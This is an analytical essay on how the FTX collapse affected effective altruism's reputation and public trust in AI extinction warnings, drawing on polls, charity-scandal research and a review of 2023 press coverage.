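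A year later, *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported that satisfaction had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77. By then FTX was one complaint among many. Of the people who explained why they were dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, fewer than the 22% who objected to how the movement chose its causes. About 16% thought the movement paid too much attention to AI and other threats to humanity's survival. Only 398 people took part, and anyone who had left the movement in disgust was unlikely to be among them.

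By the autumn of 2023, the movement's public data on what people did looked much worse than its survey results, and behavior is often better evidence than survey answers.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers, average change per month | +289 (June 2020 to early November 2022) | −153 (December 2022 to early September 2023) |
| New pledges to give away a share of income | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
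| Monthly donors through EA Funds, compared with a year earlier | Higher in every month since the service began in 2017 | About 20% lower by September 2023 |
| Rise in the number of donors from November to December | 36% on average over five years | 6% in 2022 |
| Monthly users of the movement's online forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | About level in the year to August 2023 |

The usual December rush of donations mostly didn't happen in 2022, a few weeks after the bankruptcy. That timing is hard to explain without FTX. The long run of newsletter losses also began just after the collapse, following more than two years of nearly unbroken growth.

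But 2022 was an unusually strong year to compare with. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out that August with a great deal of publicity, and FTX had been paying for outreach. Some of the decline would have happened once both stopped. There were also other controversies in early 2023, including a sexual misconduct scandal, an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a renewed row about Wytham Abbey. The newsletter figures are net changes, so they don't show whether fewer people were signing up, probably because there was less money for outreach, or more were canceling, which is more likely to be from disgust.

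The figures for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and steers many people toward AI, showed no large effect from FTX, which suggests that the collapse did not damage everything connected with the movement. People looking for career advice may have cared less about the movement's reputation than people deciding whether to join it. It is also possible that ChatGPT was bringing in new readers just as FTX drove others away.

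### AI safety without the EA name

AI safety seems to have kept growing while effective altruism shrank. In the Netherlands, about 291 students completed university groups' introductory course on effective altruism in 2022, and about 212 in 2023. One organizer there said groups were seeing far less interest in effective altruism but a lot in AI safety. SERI MATS, a research training program, had 460 applicants for about 60 places in the summer of 2023. Berger said Open Philanthropy's grantees had contributed to that year's main events in AI policy, including the May statement and the summit at Bletchley Park. He had reason to want his grants to look successful, but the Center for AI Safety, at least, clearly contributed to the statement.

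The longer record of grants supports the same conclusion. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) first concluded that the movement's grantmaking had declined steadily since FTX collapsed, but withdrew that conclusion after readers pointed out that the data left out some donors. A breakdown of Open Philanthropy's giving showed more money for AI than in previous years and about the same amount for other long-term risks.

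Part of effective altruism's apparent decline may have come from growing interest in AI. Before 2023, someone worried about AI often had to go through the movement to find courses, colleagues or a grant. Once AI was in the news every day, that person could go straight to an AI safety group without subscribing to a newsletter about effective altruism. This would lower the movement's numbers even if nobody had thought about FTX. It probably explains only part of the fall, since it can't easily account for existing donors who stopped giving.

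Many effective altruists also stopped using the movement's name. In the follow-up survey, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers found that 31% of respondents still promoted EA projects or ideas but no longer referred to "EA". Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and only 6% had stopped permanently. One reader compared those who had stopped temporarily to cryptocurrency promoters, who go quiet when prices crash and resume when prices recover.

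The argument for separating AI safety from effective altruism was that people could worry about AI without accepting the movement's philosophy, so an AI safety group that kept the name took on the reputation of FTX and Wytham Abbey and gained little from it. Moss, discussing the survey with readers, thought it entirely possible that the name had been tarnished and that people would do better to promote projects without it. But he also saw a disadvantage in replacing an established name with separate causes and new phrases that nobody recognized. He wanted research on how the public reacted to each name before recommending a change.

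There is less evidence about organizations than about individuals. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", on the grounds that AI and pandemics could also threaten people alive now. That would have been a good reason even without FTX. In March 2024 Berger was more direct about the movement as a whole, writing that he wanted "a little more independence from a community and brand" that Open Philanthropy couldn't control and didn't want to.

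It was much easier for a group to drop the effective altruist name than to replace its funder. Open Philanthropy was still the largest funder of effective altruist organizations and of AI safety, so a group that took the movement's name off its website often still had the same donor. Someone who had never heard of effective altruism wouldn't make the connection, but a reporter could find it in a few minutes by looking up the group's grants.

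## What the public knew and thought

The FTX scandal can lower a person's trust in a warning about AI only if they know about FTX, connect it with effective altruism, connect effective altruism with the warning, and hold that connection against the warning. Most people will never look up who funds an AI safety group. Those who don't make these connections may still reject the warning for other reasons.

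The share of people affected shrinks quickly in a chain like this, because the fractions multiply. Suppose half the public knows about FTX, a tenth of them connect it with effective altruism, half of those connect effective altruism with the warning, and half of those lose trust. Then the scandal turns 1.25% of the public against the warning (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). Those numbers are invented, but polls give reasonable estimates of some of the real ones. The polls are all American, so they don't measure British opinion before the summit at Bletchley Park.

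### Who had heard of FTX

Most Americans had heard at least a little about the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX soon after it happened. YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022) polled 1,000 American adult citizens from 18 to 21 November, starting a week after the bankruptcy. About 17% had heard a lot about it, 42% a little and 41% nothing at all. Bankman-Fried was less familiar, and 58% weren't sure what they thought of him.

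YouGov (2023) polled another 1,000 people between 4 and 10 October 2023, as Sam Bankman-Fried's trial began, and found that 12% had heard a lot about it and 40% a little. Opinions of him seem to have worsened. YouGov's article gives 37% favorable and 13% unfavorable, but these figures have almost certainly been swapped, because the article describes them as a decline from 16% favorable and 26% unfavorable.

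The public then began to forget. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a repeated poll about charity and its causes, first surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024. About 19% said they had heard of FTX and 22% of Bankman-Fried. These figures were 16% and 20% in a survey of about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. YouGov's figure of 59% was probably higher partly because its question explained what FTX was and what had happened to it. No comparable figures for 2026 seem to be public.

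### Who had heard of effective altruism

Far fewer people knew about effective altruism. When YouGov asked, "Are you familiar with effective altruism?", 28% said yes in November 2022 and 22% did in October 2023. Many of them probably said yes because they recognized the two words or didn't want to seem ignorant. If the answers were accurate, the movement became less well known during a year of news about its most famous donor, which is hard to believe.

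Rethink Priorities tries to correct for people claiming to have heard of effective altruism when they haven't. It asks people to pick the terms they have heard of from a long list, then asks anyone who picks "effective altruism" to explain it. An explanation passes the strict check if it clearly refers to the movement's main ideas or to people associated with it, and a vaguer one can pass a looser check. The list also contains decoys. In 2024, 8% of people claimed to have heard of the made-up term "Globally Neutral Advocacy", while only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism.

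| Date | Pollster and sample | Claimed to know EA | Passed looser check | Passed stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Rethink Priorities, 6,130 US adults | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| 18–21 November 2022 | YouGov, 1,000 US adult citizens | 28% | No check | No check |
| 4–10 October 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 US adult citizens | 22% | No check | No check |
| 6 October 2023 | Rethink Priorities, US adults | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
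| July–September 2024 | Rethink Priorities, 4,890 US adults | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | Rethink Priorities, about 5,600 US adults | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

The October 2023 polls by Rethink Priorities and YouGov overlapped, so they make a good comparison. Given their margins of error, they hardly disagree about how many people claimed to know effective altruism. They disagree about how many of those people really did, and Rethink Priorities' estimate is much more convincing because YouGov didn't check.

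Even the checked figures may be too high, because some of the people who passed the check had probably looked up effective altruism before explaining it. In the April 2022 survey, 10.4% of those who passed the strict check claimed to have heard of "gastronomic realism", an extremely obscure philosophical term, compared with 2.8% of all respondents.

These estimates show no sign that FTX made effective altruism much better known. If anything they went down, though the researchers regard the 2022 and 2023 results as roughly in line, and small changes are hard to measure when so few people know the term. The movement's leading figures were obscure too. In 2024 about 2% of people recognized the names of MacAskill and Bostrom, about the same as for a person the researchers had invented.

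Awareness of effective altruism was higher than the national average among men, people with high incomes, people aged about 25 to 45 and people with more education. At elite universities it may have been above 10%.

### Who connected the two

The most often cited figures come from *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary that Ben West, then interim managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, introduced in June 2023. Rethink Priorities polled the general public before the collapse and again in February and March 2023, when it also included more educated and informed groups. About 99% of respondents who knew of effective altruism didn't mention FTX.

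In a separate survey of American campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, 233 students had encountered effective altruism. Of these, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when saying what the term meant or where they had first heard it. In May 2023 the Centre asked organizers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and their average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two brought up FTX, both to say that they hadn't seen any effect.

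In the 2023 polling, the few people who knew about both effective altruism and FTX thought much worse of the movement than those who knew only about effective altruism. The gap between the two groups' averages was 1.5 times the typical spread of individual answers (d = −1.5). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew about both rated the movement below about 93% of those who knew only about effective altruism. This is a huge difference, but the estimate has wide uncertainty because so few people knew about both.

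Later polls also linked FTX to lower opinions of effective altruism. In 2024, nine respondents alluded to FTX when explaining effective altruism, and all nine disliked the movement. They made up more than half of the respondents who knew of the movement and disliked it. In 2025, people who passed the strict check and had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 for those who hadn't heard of FTX.

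Learning about FTX probably turned some of these nine people against effective altruism. But Rethink Priorities pointed out that they may have disliked the movement already and welcomed a concrete example. In that case, their answers would reflect rhetorical use of FTX rather than an association effect. People who remember FTX are also likely to follow technology and finance news, where they would have come across other criticisms of effective altruism.

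Approval of the movement's basic idea didn't fall during FTX's year in the news. YouGov told respondents that effective altruism advocates using evidence and reasoning to do the most good possible with given resources, then asked whether they approved. In November 2022, 61% did, compared with 67% in October 2023. That definition is hard to object to, so the results are weak evidence of what people thought of the movement itself.

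Rethink Priorities used a fuller description that mentioned risks from AI and found a small decline in approval between 2024 and 2025. The decline was larger among Republicans, whose positive responses fell from 59% to 50%. FTX is a poor explanation for the decline, because fewer people had heard of FTX in 2025 than in 2024.

Internet searches suggest that people who looked up effective altruism were more likely than others to connect it with FTX. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) compared the searches Google listed as most related to "effective altruism". In the first three months of 2022, one of the 19 was clearly negative. In the summer of 2023, eight of 19 were, and half of those concerned FTX, such as "sbf effective altruism". Google's list doesn't show how many people made each search. Total interest in the term had returned to its old level by March 2023.

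### What people thought of the warning itself

None of these surveys included a question about whether FTX had changed anyone's mind about AI. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults about the Center for AI Safety's statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of its release. An estimated 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

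The statement had majority support about seven months after FTX failed. Support might have been higher without the scandal. But FTX's payments to the Center can't have affected the result, because they weren't reported until October.

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans online and asked them to explain their reactions to the statement. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

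The most common objection, in 36% of the answers, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. About 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups argued that people would keep AI under control or that its benefits deserved more attention. No theme concerned effective altruism, FTX or the motives of the people behind the statement. Only two people objected that AI has no physical body, and the researchers gave that objection its own category, so they would probably have noticed if several people had complained about the Center's donors.

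This is decent evidence that ordinary opponents of the statement were thinking about AI and not about Bankman-Fried. It would be stronger if the respondents had definitely known who wrote the statement, but the study doesn't specify whether they saw the Center's name, and people have little reason to criticize an organization they haven't been told about. The researchers also acknowledged that people don't always know why they believe things.

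Worry about AI grew over the following year. In April 2023, 27% of Americans said they didn't worry about it at all in their daily lives, and by the summer of 2024 that had fallen to 19%. The share who worried a lot rose from 7% to 11%. In the 2024 poll, people agreed more strongly with the view that advanced AI could seriously endanger humanity than with the view that developers should build it as fast as possible.

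### How large the direct effect could be

About 3% of American adults knew of effective altruism in October 2023. If all of them also knew about Bankman-Fried and connected the movement with the AI warnings, and half of them rejected the warnings for that reason, the scandal would have lowered average acceptance by roughly 1.5 percentage points (0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015). Without the scandal, agreement with the Center's statement would have been about 60.5% rather than 59%.

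The assumption that FTX stopped half of this group from accepting the warning is very pessimistic, because FTX could only have had that effect on people who would otherwise have accepted it. If 60% of the group would have accepted the warning, FTX would have had to change the minds of five out of every six of them.

If only 5.6% of the people who know of effective altruism make the connection, as in the student survey, and half of those reject the warning, the fall is 0.03 × 0.056 × 0.5 = 0.00084, or about 0.08 percentage points. That is roughly one adult in 1,200.

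A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of three or four points, which is too large to detect either effect. The lack of a visible drop in support therefore doesn't show that FTX had no effect on the public. The direct effect was probably small, though, because so few people knew enough to be affected.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

The 5.6% figure is probably too low. A student who heard about effective altruism from a friend in 2020, and lost all respect for it when FTX failed, would still answer that she first heard of it from a friend. One reader of West's summary made this objection and suggested asking people directly whether they had concerns about effective altruism, and what they were. The true share could be several times higher. But the 1.5-point estimate doesn't depend on this figure, because it already assumes that everyone who knows of effective altruism connects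 it with FTX.

A more serious problem is that people didn't need to know about effective altruism to connect Bankman-Fried with AI warnings. Anyone who had heard of him could understand that he had funded an AI group. In October 2023, about 52% of Americans had heard of his trial. If one in twenty of them had learned that he funded AI safety groups, and half of those had rejected the warnings as a result, acceptance of the warnings would have fallen by 1.3 percentage points. If all of them had learned it, the same rejection rate would have lowered acceptance by 26 points.

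Nothing like that happened in 2023, because the Center's FTX money came to light late and mainly in the legal and financial press. But 1.5 points isn't a true upper limit. The damage could have been much larger if someone had spent enough money publicizing the connection.

The calculation also assumes that each person forms an opinion alone, but most people learn about AI from the news. A reporter who knows about FTX might write a more skeptical article about an extinction warning because of it. Her readers may then trust the warning less without having heard of Bankman-Fried, and a survey question about FTX would not identify them. Officials can matter even more, since a handful of them can decide whether a proposal advances. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims that FTX had alarmed people in policy more than others. West thought that effective altruists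 working in policy probably overestimated how much outsiders cared.

Rethink Priorities, which did the polling, has ties to effective altruism. It studies the movement's members and has run surveys with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and both organizations had an interest in finding that FTX had done little damage. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* says that earlier accounts of the surveys made the results sound too harmless. But Rethink Priorities also published the result that looked worst for the movement, the low ratings from people who knew about FTX, as well as the unflattering finding that hardly anyone has heard of effective altruism. Its methods for measuring awareness are better than YouGov's, so its ties are a better reason to doubt how it presents the numbers than to doubt the numbers themselves.

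### When one charity's scandal hurts another

Research on other scandals gives some idea of how far blame spreads. Yin, Mao and Ke (2021), in *Charity Misconduct on Public Health Issues Impairs Willingness to Offer Help*, randomly assigned 440 Chinese adults, mostly students, to read a made-up news story in which a charity either misused donations or spent them properly. Participants then rated their willingness to donate from 1 to 100.

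Participants' average willingness to give to the charity in the story was 72.3 when it had behaved well and 5.6 when it had behaved badly. For a charity of their own choosing, the averages were 75.7 after the good story and 69.6 after the bad one. So the bad story also reduced willingness to give to other charities, but by only about a tenth as much. Even this may overstate the effect, because the comparison group had read about a charity doing good work, which might have made them more generous than usual.

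In another experiment, Yin and colleagues found that the bad story made people less willing to help even when no charity was involved. Participants also gave less money to a stranger in a game where they could divide 100 yuan however they liked. A scandal can apparently make people a little less generous in general, which would harm AI safety groups no more than other groups.

The Oxfam scandal of February 2018 provides a test outside the laboratory. That month, news broke that staff of the British aid charity had used prostitutes while working in Haiti. Devpolicy (2018), a blog about aid policy, compared Australians' trust in aid groups before and after the news, using answers from just over 1,000 people in late 2017 and another 500 in March 2018. Average trust fell by a fifth of a point on a scale from zero to ten, a drop that could easily have been due to chance.

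The blog also tested whether people were failing to connect aid groups with Oxfam. A further 500 Australians, chosen at random, got a version of the question that named Oxfam as an example of an aid group, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those to the ordinary version. However, their trust was significantly lower than the level measured in 2017, though the change in wording may explain some of that difference.

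In Britain, which was much more directly involved in the scandal, Sight Magazine reported a poll in which the share of people with confidence in charities fell from 60% to 54%. The research firm that ran the poll concluded that the scandal mostly hurt overseas aid agencies, which people already trusted less, and did not hurt other kinds of charity.

People sound much more negative when pollsters ask them about a scandal directly. Charity Times' *Over half of donors feel 'negatively' about the charity sector post-Oxfam scandal* reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people. Over 60% said they viewed the charity sector negatively after the allegations, and more than a third said they were less inclined to donate to charities at all. If a third of donors had really pulled back, the other polls should have clearly shown it. A survey that asked, "Did FTX make you trust AI warnings less?" would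 probably overstate the effect in the same way.

*Spreading the News*, a study of American nonprofits that had lost assets to fraud or theft, found that donations fell after the nonprofits disclosed the loss in their tax filings, and fell further when the news reported it. The size of the loss affected donations only when there was news coverage. Donors were more forgiving when a nonprofit recovered more of the money and improved its governance.

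Oxfam was an aid group, so it was natural to wonder about other aid groups after its scandal, but FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that gave money to AI safety. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on commercial brands in which a scandal hurt competitors only under certain conditions. It would be surprising if blame spread more easily from a cryptocurrency exchange to a research nonprofit than it did from Oxfam to other charities.

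But the Center for AI Safety had taken money from FTX, and taking a fraudster's money can make a group look bad in a way that merely resembling him doesn't. Learning who paid for a warning might also lower trust even when the donor is honest, because people suspect that donors buy opinions. The studies of scandals can't separate these reactions.

### The missing experiment

A randomized experiment could separate them, but nobody seems to have run one. Every respondent would read the Center's 22-word statement, and only the information about its source would vary. One group would see the statement alone, and another would also see the Center's name. A third group would also learn that the Center had received $6.5 million from FTX, whose founder was later convicted of fraud, and a fourth would instead learn that it had received the same amount from Open Philanthropy.

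Everyone would then say whether they agreed with the statement, how much they trusted the Center, and whether they supported a particular policy, such as safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. If the Open Philanthropy version scored below the version with only the Center's name, the difference would measure how much disclosing any large donor lowers scores. If the FTX version scored lower still, the further drop would measure the additional effect of FTX.

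The experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall from 59% agreement. That is only slightly more people than Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2025. The experiment would be worth repeating with journalists and legislative staff, though recruiting enough of them would be hard.

The experiment would measure only the effect of learning about the connection. Researchers would need a separate survey to find out how many people already knew. They could ask whether respondents had heard that Bankman-Fried funded groups that warn about AI, and include an invented donor to identify those who claim to have heard of everything. If the FTX version lowered agreement by ten points, and 2% of the public knew about the connection, agreement across the whole public would fall by 0.2 points.

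Running the experiment now would not fully show how people reacted in 2023. Many people have forgotten FTX since then, and far more have used AI and formed their own opinions of it. A weak reaction today could mean that the connection to FTX never mattered much, or that it mattered while Bankman-Fried was on trial but no longer does.

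## How journalists used the FTX connection

Few people outside effective altruism connected FTX with AI safety on their own. If the scandal turned many people against the movement's warnings about AI, it was probably because journalists made the connection for them. Journalists had the material to do so by the end of 2022. Fortune had reported in November that the collapse had split AI researchers, and FTX's stake in Anthropic was public.

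Journalists who mentioned FTX in stories about AI risk used it as a label to identify effective altruism, as evidence of a conflict of interest, or as a reason to disbelieve the warnings. A writer who uses it as a label spends half a sentence on it and makes no argument. At the other extreme, a writer who claims that the warnings are an attempt to recover from FTX attacks the motives of nearly everyone in the movement who makes them.

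### FTX as a label

In October 2023 Politico published one of the year's most critical stories, an investigation titled *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It showed that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Bordelon introduced effective altruism as "a movement made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", but did not mention FTX or Bankman-Fried again in the very long article.

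The description is a fair enough way to identify a movement that most readers didn't know. But Moskovitz would have been more relevant to mention, since he, not Bankman-Fried, was paying for the fellows. A congressional aide who had never heard of effective altruism might have remembered only that it had something to do with a disgraced cryptocurrency founder, which would be an association effect whether or not Bordelon intended one.

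Bordelon doesn't seem to have tried hard to use FTX against anyone. The article traced Anthropic's investors and board members in some detail, including Moskovitz's part in a $124 million investment round in 2021, but left out FTX, which had invested about four times as much as that whole round. The article also mentioned the Center for AI Safety's $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy but not its $6.5 million from FTX, which became public in a court filing 12 days later.

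### FTX as a conflict of interest

In the weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, Byline Times published an investigation of the British government's AI taskforce by the nonprofit The Citizens. The Citizens also introduced effective altruism to readers by mentioning FTX's collapse, but went further by listing Paul Christiano's seat on the board of Ought, an FTX grantee, among the reasons to worry about the taskforce's independence.

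A conflict of interest requires a private interest that could influence a public decision, and by then it was hard to find one here. FTX had been bankrupt for almost a year. Its creditors stood to gain from anything that raised the value of its Anthropic shares, but they had no obvious way to influence Christiano, except perhaps through the possibility of a lawsuit against Ought.

The same investigation contained better examples. Matt Clifford, the vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board and the prime minister's joint representative for the summit, had co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had invested in it in 2017 and again in 2022. DeepMind was one of the companies whose technology the taskforce was there to examine, so an adviser had a current financial relationship with someone who had a large stake in the advice.

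The Citizens also made a moral argument, quoting the writer Daniel Kuhn's view that anyone who took Bankman-Fried's money should feel obliged to return it, because the collapse had hurt more than a million customers. Kuhn may well be right, but whether to return the money was a question for Ought's board and had little to do with whether Christiano would give good advice about AI.

The government department in charge of the taskforce did not respond to a request for comment. One unanswered question, more important than the grant to Ought, was whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he used to work.

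### FTX as a reason for disbelief

Fast Company's *Will AI wipe out humanity?*, an opinion essay published soon after the May statement, is the clearest attempt to use FTX as an argument against the warning itself. Its writer argued that FTX had badly damaged effective altruism's reputation just before ChatGPT made people anxious about AI. If the movement could convince the world that AI might kill everyone, it could say "I told you so" and win back the respect it had lost. The writer called this "a clear path to EA redemption", and added that Bankman-Fried, who had talked about AI killing everyone, had turned out to be a fraud.

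People who had worried about AI for ten years would have had a great deal to say after the release of GPT-4 even if FTX had been an honest company. Some effective altruists plausibly also wanted to be proved right about something after FTX collapsed, but that motive isn't needed to explain why they spoke up in 2023.

The essay was also milder than its central accusation suggests. The writer accepted that most effective altruists were sincerely alarmed and that extinction could conceivably become a risk one day, and told readers to listen to their arguments while remembering their incentives. The writer noted that the organization behind the statement got most of its money from effective altruists, but apparently didn't know that about half of it had come from FTX.

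### Ten reports on the May statement

Nobody seems to have published a full count of how often the press mentioned FTX in stories about AI risk. A sample of ten news reports and newsletters about the Center for AI Safety's statement gives a rough idea. They appeared when the statement came out and are from The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post, the Associated Press, Reuters, NPR, CNN, ABC News, the BBC and Fortune.

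None of the ten mentioned FTX, Bankman-Fried or effective altruism.

Four of the articles mostly covered the statement and who had signed it: *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (MPR News, 2023, carrying NPR's report), *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI* (The Business Standard, carrying Reuters' report), *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk* (Fung, CNN, 2023), and *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, ABC News, 2023).

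The other six gave space to skeptics, who had other objections:

- Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, told New York Times readers that some skeptics thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers.
- BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* included the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's complaint that disaster scenarios had distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.
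- O'Brien, for the Associated Press, reported complaints that AI companies were using the warnings to exaggerate what their products could do.
- The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), which carried The Washington Post's report, added that companies might hype distant risks to get ahead of rules about nearer ones.
- Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, argued in a Fortune newsletter that the statement made AI sound powerful without asking its makers to do anything that might limit them.
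- Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported the tech writer Alex Kantrowitz's remark that the Center's funding was opaque.

The Los Angeles Times came closest to finding the FTX connection. It asked the Center where its money came from and got no immediate reply. A full answer would have included FTX's payments, but Kantrowitz suspected a link to AI executives who wanted regulation and showed no sign of having FTX in mind.

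Meyer probably knew about the FTX connection but didn't mention it in Fortune. Meyer drew on an interview by a colleague, Jeremy Kahn, who had written the magazine's November 2022 report on FTX and AI researchers. Meyer was also openly skeptical of the statement and had good reason to use anything that counted against it. The report in The Spokesman-Review still described a division between researchers who warned of doomsday and others who called this a distraction, but it no longer mentioned FTX.

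These reports are decent evidence that the Center still had standing with journalists. Seven of the ten quoted its director, Dan Hendrycks, and the reporters generally introduced the Center as just a nonprofit. Two of the reports also named David Krueger, the Cambridge professor who, according to Fung, had first proposed the statement. Neither mentioned any funding from effective altruist bodies, though Byline Times later reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from them.

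The count leaves out the pause letter, whose coverage was largely about Elon Musk. Four of six major reports named Musk in the headline: *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023); *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (The New York Times, 2023); *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (Narayan, Hu and colleagues); and *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023). The exceptions were NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) and Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. Kelly also described the Future of Life Institute as "a nonprofit backed by Musk", so readers who wanted to blame the letter on a rich man could already blame Musk.

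Ten reports are too few to show that the press as a whole ignored FTX. If a tenth of all reports had mentioned it, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35). This sample also isn't random, since it contains only English-language reports from large American and British outlets, most of them written on deadline within a day of the statement.

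### The autumn stories

The autumn sample is even smaller, with three stories about the networks behind AI policy: Bordelon's investigation, the Byline Times story, and a Fortune newsletter by Lazzaro (2023), *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The first two mentioned FTX, Bankman-Fried and effective altruism, while Lazzaro mentioned none of them.

Two other articles don't belong in the count because they were about effective altruism and so were bound to mention FTX. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) is a long essay in the New Statesman, and *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult obsessed with AI* (Bordelon, 2023) is Politico's December follow-up.

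Two out of three is much more than none out of ten, but the samples contain different kinds of journalism. A reporter with three hours to cover a statement writes about who signed it. Reporters who spend weeks investigating a policy network look into its funding, which in AI safety would soon lead them to effective altruism.

The exceptions suggest that the kind of story mattered at least as much as when it was published. Fast Company's essay appeared within weeks of the ten reports but relied on FTX more than either autumn investigation did. Lazzaro wrote during Bankman-Fried's trial and didn't mention it.

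### Why the autumn coverage was harsher

The stories got harsher in the autumn, though the sample can't show by how much. The fraud trial is the obvious explanation, but the advocates' growing influence and the November crisis at OpenAI may also have contributed. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Date in 2023 | Story or event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | The New Statesman publishes McBain's essay |
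| 3 October | Bankman-Fried's trial opens |
| 13 October | Politico publishes Bordelon's investigation |
| 17 October | Lazzaro retells it in Fortune |
| 25 October | FTX asks a court for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety |
| 2 November | The jury convicts Bankman-Fried |
| 3 November | The New Statesman reissues McBain's essay |
| 17 November | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman |
| December | Politico publishes Bordelon's follow-up |

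The trial gave editors a reason to run stories about effective altruism. The New Statesman reissued McBain's essay the day after the verdict, with a new note at the top about the conviction. McBain described how the movement's money went to AI safety and how Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn had all backed Anthropic. MacAskill declined to be interviewed, citing work commitments.

The trial is a worse explanation for the investigations of policy networks. Bordelon published his article in the trial's second week but didn't mention the trial. If the trial had prompted it, the article would probably have included at least a sentence about the testimony or what FTX had paid for.

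The advocates' growing influence explains much more, because a lot of what Bordelon reported was new. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the government, $5.5 million in April to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, privately circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. In September at least two Horizon fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI. Hardly any of this could have been reported in March, and it would have been worth reporting even if FTX had never existed.

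In Britain, too, The Citizens had no taskforce to investigate before 2023 and no summit to serve as a deadline. Some of the hostility therefore resulted from the movement's success in gaining influence in government, since reporters have little reason to investigate a movement that officials ignore.

All of the stories in the count were published before the OpenAI crisis, so it could not have influenced them. On 17 November the company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had a deal to return. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators treated the episode as the movement's second disaster in about a year.

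The crisis makes it hard to interpret anything from later that year. Bordelon's December article reported that people increasingly described effective altruism as a cult. They could have been thinking of FTX, the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, or neither. McBain reported that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had already called the movement a "dangerous cult" earlier in the year. Comparing the spring with the whole period from September to December would risk attributing to FTX some of the damage that OpenAI's board caused.

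### Would the stories survive without FTX?

FTX takes up half a sentence in Bordelon's story, and the main charge stands without it. The charge was that a foundation with close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was paying people who might help write the rules for both companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

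The organizations' replies weren't about him either. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the organization had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and called the idea that it was after money "misguided". He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the program did not pursue particular policies, but didn't answer a question about how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND and two other think tanks said donors did not control their work.

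Moskovitz's promise is a reasonable answer to the suggestion of greed, but it doesn't address the complaint that one donor had too much influence. The denials about screening look weaker, because an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that they didn't need any particular worldview. None of these questions depends on the FTX connection.

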